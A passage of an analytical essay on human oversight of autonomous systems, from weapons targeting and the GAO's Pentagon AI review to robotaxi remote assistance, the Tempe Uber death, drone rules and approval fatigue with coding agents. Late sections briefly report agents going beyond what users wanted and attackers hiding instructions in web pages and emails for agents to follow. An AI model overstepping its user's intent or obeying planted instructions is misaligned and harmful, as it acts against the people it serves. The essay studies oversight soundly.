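How much further control is necessary depends on the weapon and the setting. Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander might also have to mark areas where the weapon may not fire. If it could not tell tanks from cars in the streets, a person would have to supervise it, and the commander would decide beforehand whether it should stop attacking if jamming cut its link to that person.

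Commanders would also have to train their forces, seek out reasonably available information, and report and investigate possible violations. They could not trust a superior's assurance that the weapon was reliable if they should have known it was not. A superior who gave a false assurance might also face discipline.

Miller accepts that nobody may be guilty the first time a weapon does something unforeseeable, just as when an unexpected fault sends a satellite-guided bomb astray. But the commander must then have the incident investigated, and cannot call it unforeseeable if it keeps happening. This partly avoids the problem that machines commit no crimes, because the wrong is the commander's own failure to act on a known danger.

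The "first time" may last longer than Miller suggests, because a software update can introduce new errors, and a thousand drones running the same software could make the same mistake in one afternoon, before anyone has investigated. Investigators also need to be able to reconstruct why the software acted as it did. Miller thinks that without this ability, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. The Geneva experts' final text leaves out explainability and traceability, so it does not encourage states to build weapons that investigators can examine.

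Miller's definition would satisfy those who think commanders can decide in advance, but not campaigners who want a person to choose each human target, because a commander could meet every duty without knowing who would die.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also fill the gap by wrongly blaming the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this operator's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, its designers and its managers. Elish's examples include the test driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

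Elish's most detailed case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

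Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse, which Elish does not dispute, but managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped to start the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money. The operators' choices were the last in a long series and the easiest for reporters to describe.

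The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are compatible. When nobody clearly deserves the blame for a death, an organisation has a reason to blame whoever was at the console. If a human must approve each attack, there is always such a person, even if they were approving one attack a minute. But armed forces do not always make that person a scapegoat, and in the Kabul case they blamed nobody. Elish's evidence comes from civilian accidents, so it shows a danger for drone operators but not how common it is.

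### One strike and four people

Suppose an air force sends out a drone that may attack any rocket launcher it finds over the next two hours. An operator watches and has ten seconds to stop each attack. At sunset, the drone mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher and fires a missile that kills three farm workers.

The software mistakes one ordinary lorry in 1,000 for a launcher in good daylight, and one in 50 when the sun is low. If 40 lorries pass in two hours and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4% in daylight and 55% in low sun. So a commander who knew only the daylight figure might reasonably have approved the flight, but one who knew both should not have let it continue towards dusk.

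| Person | What they did | Reason to blame them | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Trained the software mostly on daylight images and told the air force so | Could have collected more images | Disclosed the weakness |
| Tester | Measured the low-sun error rate and recorded it in an annex | Could have insisted on a warning at the front | Reported the figure accurately |
| Commander | Read a summary that gave only the daylight rate and approved the flight | Could have asked about other conditions | Relied on the staff's summary |
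| Operator | Was looking at another drone and missed the countdown | Had the power to stop the attack | Had four drones and ten seconds |

Sparrow's first reason for clearing programmers applies here, because the designer gave a warning and the air force bought the drone knowing its limits. On Miller's account, the commander seems the most open to blame, because the annex was available and the commander's duty to seek information included asking for it. But Cherry and Johnson point out that the law judges commanders on what they could know at the time. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable commander would have asked for the annex.

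An inquiry could truthfully report that the operator failed to stop the attack. If it reported only that, it would make the operator a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The staff officer who left the low-sun figure out of the summary and whoever assigned four drones to one operator may deserve more blame, but neither is in the table.

Small changes to the facts would change who is most to blame. If the designer had hidden the weakness, the designer would deserve most of the blame. If the operator had seen the pipes and let the countdown run, much of it would shift to the operator. If nobody had investigated the mistake and another drone repeated it a week later, the commander would have little excuse.

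In this story, a criminal conviction seems unlikely because nobody meant to kill civilians. The state can still be responsible under international law for what its forces do. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed going further with "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. This could help the farmers' families, but it would not give them an individual to hold responsible, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

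### The October 2026 review of ten military AI projects

Any inquiry into such a strike would need records of who approved what and how the software behaved in service. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office on 14 October 2026, gives some evidence about whether the Pentagon would have these records. It examines how the department applies its principles for responsible AI, which include clear governance and continuous monitoring.

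The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025, with project summaries updated to March 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot represent all of the Pentagon's AI projects.

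| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three "don't know" |
| Has the office identified risks in using it in operations? | Six yes, four no |
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine yes |

The three "don't know" answers matter most for responsibility. According to Miller, a commander can no longer be excused for an error once it is no longer a surprise, and without monitoring an organisation may not learn that errors are recurring. Officials on the early-stage projects may not have settled the question yet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent also complained of having too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models, an obstacle that an investigator would face too.

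The Responsible AI Working Council, which is meant to sort out such problems across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority. Four of the ten organisations had difficulties in that period that they thought the council could have eased. The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it meets. In May 2025, Representative Don Bacon told a hearing that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported.

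Seven of the ten posts in the Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI were vacant, and officials said they were unlikely to fill them during a restructuring. As part of that restructuring, the Pentagon had moved the division's parent office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, under the head of research and engineering in August 2025.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Its agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what its officials had told the auditors about the vacancies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

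The auditors asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. That makes it harder to trace people such as the tester and the staff officer in the valley case, who made their decisions long before the drone took off.

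## Supervision of driverless cars, commercial drones and software agents

Outsiders can study the supervisors of driverless cars more closely than military supervisors. The cars make mistakes on public streets, often on camera, whereas armed forces seldom publish records of how their supervisors perform. Companies that run delivery drones and software agents also have to decide how many systems one person can oversee and what that person must approve.

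### Remote driving and remote assistance

A person can help a driverless car from a distance in two ways. In *remote driving*, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a radio link. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a path while the car's software keeps driving.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, relies on remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents respond when a car sends a request, rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and that the software can reject their advice. The company told Congress in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving on US roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It would allow remote driving in only one case, to let a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph.

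Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions after a remote operator took over, including one where the car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

Delay matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance, because a car that has already stopped for assistance can usually wait. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about four metres in that time.

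### One request from start to finish

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law required approaching drivers to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

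1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

There was no crash. The software had correctly stopped the car, but the human's answer led it to drive on. Although Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, this one followed it.

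Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received an outdated picture over a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's overseas centres, and a fraction of a second's delay would hardly hide stop arms that stayed out. The preliminary account does not describe what the agent saw or how long they looked.

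Remote assistance also misses mistakes that a car's software makes with high confidence, because the car then sends no request. An agent is in the loop for actions on which the car requests help, but nobody is on the loop for the rest, and better answers from agents would not change that. In the NTSB's account of a Waymo car hitting a child in Santa Monica, California, and causing minor injuries, the remote agent became involved after the collision, calling 911 and directing the car to the kerb.

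### Cars per remote worker

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. The Chinese companies WeRide and Pony.ai report similar or lower ratios.

| Company | Cars per remote worker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty |
| WeRide | 40, but 3 in Saudi Arabia | Company figure for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier |
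| Pony.ai | 20 or about 30 | Two press reports that disagree |

Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives the WeRide figures and the lower figure for Pony.ai, and The Decoder's *Pony AI and Toyota begin rolling out 1,000 self-driving electric SUVs* gives the higher Pony.ai figure. Waymo's ratio includes cars that are parked or charging, so each agent serves fewer than 43 moving cars.

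The ratios depend mostly on how often the cars send requests for help, a figure that all seven companies Markey's office questioned refused to disclose. The ratios do not show how many cars one person could watch, because Waymo's agents do not watch any car continuously.

Waymo's published figures give a rough upper limit on how often its cars request help from remote agents. The cars drive about four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to 340 miles per agent-hour. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy no more than 70% of the time, each can answer up to 84 requests an hour, or about one for every four miles driven. The true rate could be far lower. The chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, said in 2023 that remote staff were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

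Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 465 agents on duty at once, unless the cars needed help less often.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in some cases the cars also sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had kept this precaution from its early deployment.

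At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

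If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have needed about six minutes to clear the queue, even if they ignored every other city. A car that got its answer could then reach another unlit traffic light at the next corner and send a new request.

The emergency hotline for stuck cars was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

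Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that agents might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request human approval less often. Reducing approval seems reasonable for a manoeuvre the cars perform well, although Waymo did not say how many of the 7,000 crossings an agent had confirmed.

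### The 2018 death in Tempe

Companies that test driverless cars often put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, from November 2019, reconstructed the last seconds:

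| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software kept changing its classification, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger, but a built-in delay held back the brakes |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
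| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

Because the software discarded Herzberg's track, it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard, and Uber relied on the driver to act in the meantime. But the system did not alert the driver until the second was over. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

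Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked away from the road for much of the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They identified Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

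In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was at fault, but the company that had designed the job, built in the delay and chosen a single-person crew faced no criminal penalty.

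### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The ordinary US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires the crew to keep the aircraft in sight and lets a pilot fly only one at a time. Companies need a waiver or other special approval to exceed these limits. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule for longer flights, Part 108, which would cover drones flying at or below 400 feet. The terms below come from the proposal, and any final rule may differ.

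The proposal puts the main responsibility on the company, which would need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. An *operations supervisor* at the company would be responsible for the overall safety of its flights, and a *flight coordinator* would oversee particular flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence, because the aircraft would largely fly themselves and the company would have to train its own staff.

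Under the proposal, a company with a permit could have up to 100 active delivery drones. The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per flight coordinator, leaving that to depend on the limits of the aircraft and its control system and on the company's staffing. This is sensible in one respect, because the right number depends on how often the drones need help, but a company saves money by giving each coordinator more drones. Delivery drones are less able than Waymo's cars to wait in a queue for help, because hovering drains their batteries. They therefore need somewhere to land that does not depend on a coordinator's answer.

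Making the company responsible also makes people less tempted to blame every accident on one person's mistake. If the rule had applied to a case like the one in Tempe, investigators could have started by examining the company's staffing and training.

### Approving what software agents do

A software agent that writes code or handles email may ask its user for permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends a message. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user has to do their own work while checking the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step.

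Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Users may have approved requests out of habit, but it is also possible that most of the requests were harmless. Planting errors in the requests, as proposed for targeting officers, would be a better test of whether users check what they approve.

In an Anthropic analysis of usage records, published a month earlier, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from management by consent to management by exception, and the interruptions suggest that many were still watching. The records cannot show how many errors they missed.

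Speed makes the problem harder. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each action. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take four hours, so people look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals can teach later models the wrong lessons if developers train those models on users' approvals.

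Companies report the same pressure. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, whose company makes crew-planning software for airlines, said AI now generated 22% of the company's production code. At a government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies for it. The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, so the figures do not show what is typical. They also cite earlier work finding that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it.

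#### Replacing the approval click

Software can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's March report described an AI classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It is not known whether tired users would have caught more of these cases.

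Another approach resembles the advance control directives proposed for weapons. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and reviewing them monthly would be too late to catch leaked confidential information. They propose that the research leader set out in advance rules, values and conditions for the agent to hand a decision back, then inspect its records and revise the rules.

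This arrangement can fail if the rules are incomplete, the agent misinterprets or breaks them, or the person inspecting the records overlooks a problem. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the rules must answer for the result, even if not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They would keep live intervention, since the rules determine when the agent must stop and ask. But an agent that fails to recognise such a moment will carry on, like a car that sends no request.

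### The oversight duty in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
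- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors in the flight simulator experiment.

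The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes beyond requiring a human in the loop by covering what that person must be able to understand and do. But it doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors the person must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such frameworks for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Baum and colleagues think setting limits in advance could arguably satisfy the article. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the Act's high-risk category, and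 the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What changes when someone wants the system to fail

Civilian evidence about people's limits applies fairly directly to weapons. A soldier can look away from a screen, as Vasquez did, or give a wrong answer to a simple question. The San Francisco blackout is also a warning for any force that requires approval for each attack, because an enemy could deliberately create the same kind of queue. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 30 cheap decoys would occupy one officer for five hours. Disruption can take little effort. In 2023, protesters immobilised driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

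Civilian success rates are a much less reliable guide to how autonomous systems will perform in defence. Waymo can learn from millions of miles a week on streets where almost everyone wants its cars to avoid a crash, so last month's results are a fair guide to next month's. An enemy who learns what a targeting system misses will exploit that weakness, so the system's past results are less likely to hold. A car can also stop when its software is unsure, usually causing only a traffic jam, but if a ship's defensive gun stops during an attack, the ship may be lost.

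Software agents come closest to the military case because they already have opponents. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails, hoping an agent will follow them, and they benefit if the resulting request looks like the many harmless ones the user has already approved. To find out whether its approvals work, a company therefore has to hire people to try to get harmful requests approved. Armed forces that plant errors to test their targeting officers could likewise have a team design decoys and false records to fool the particular software the officers use.
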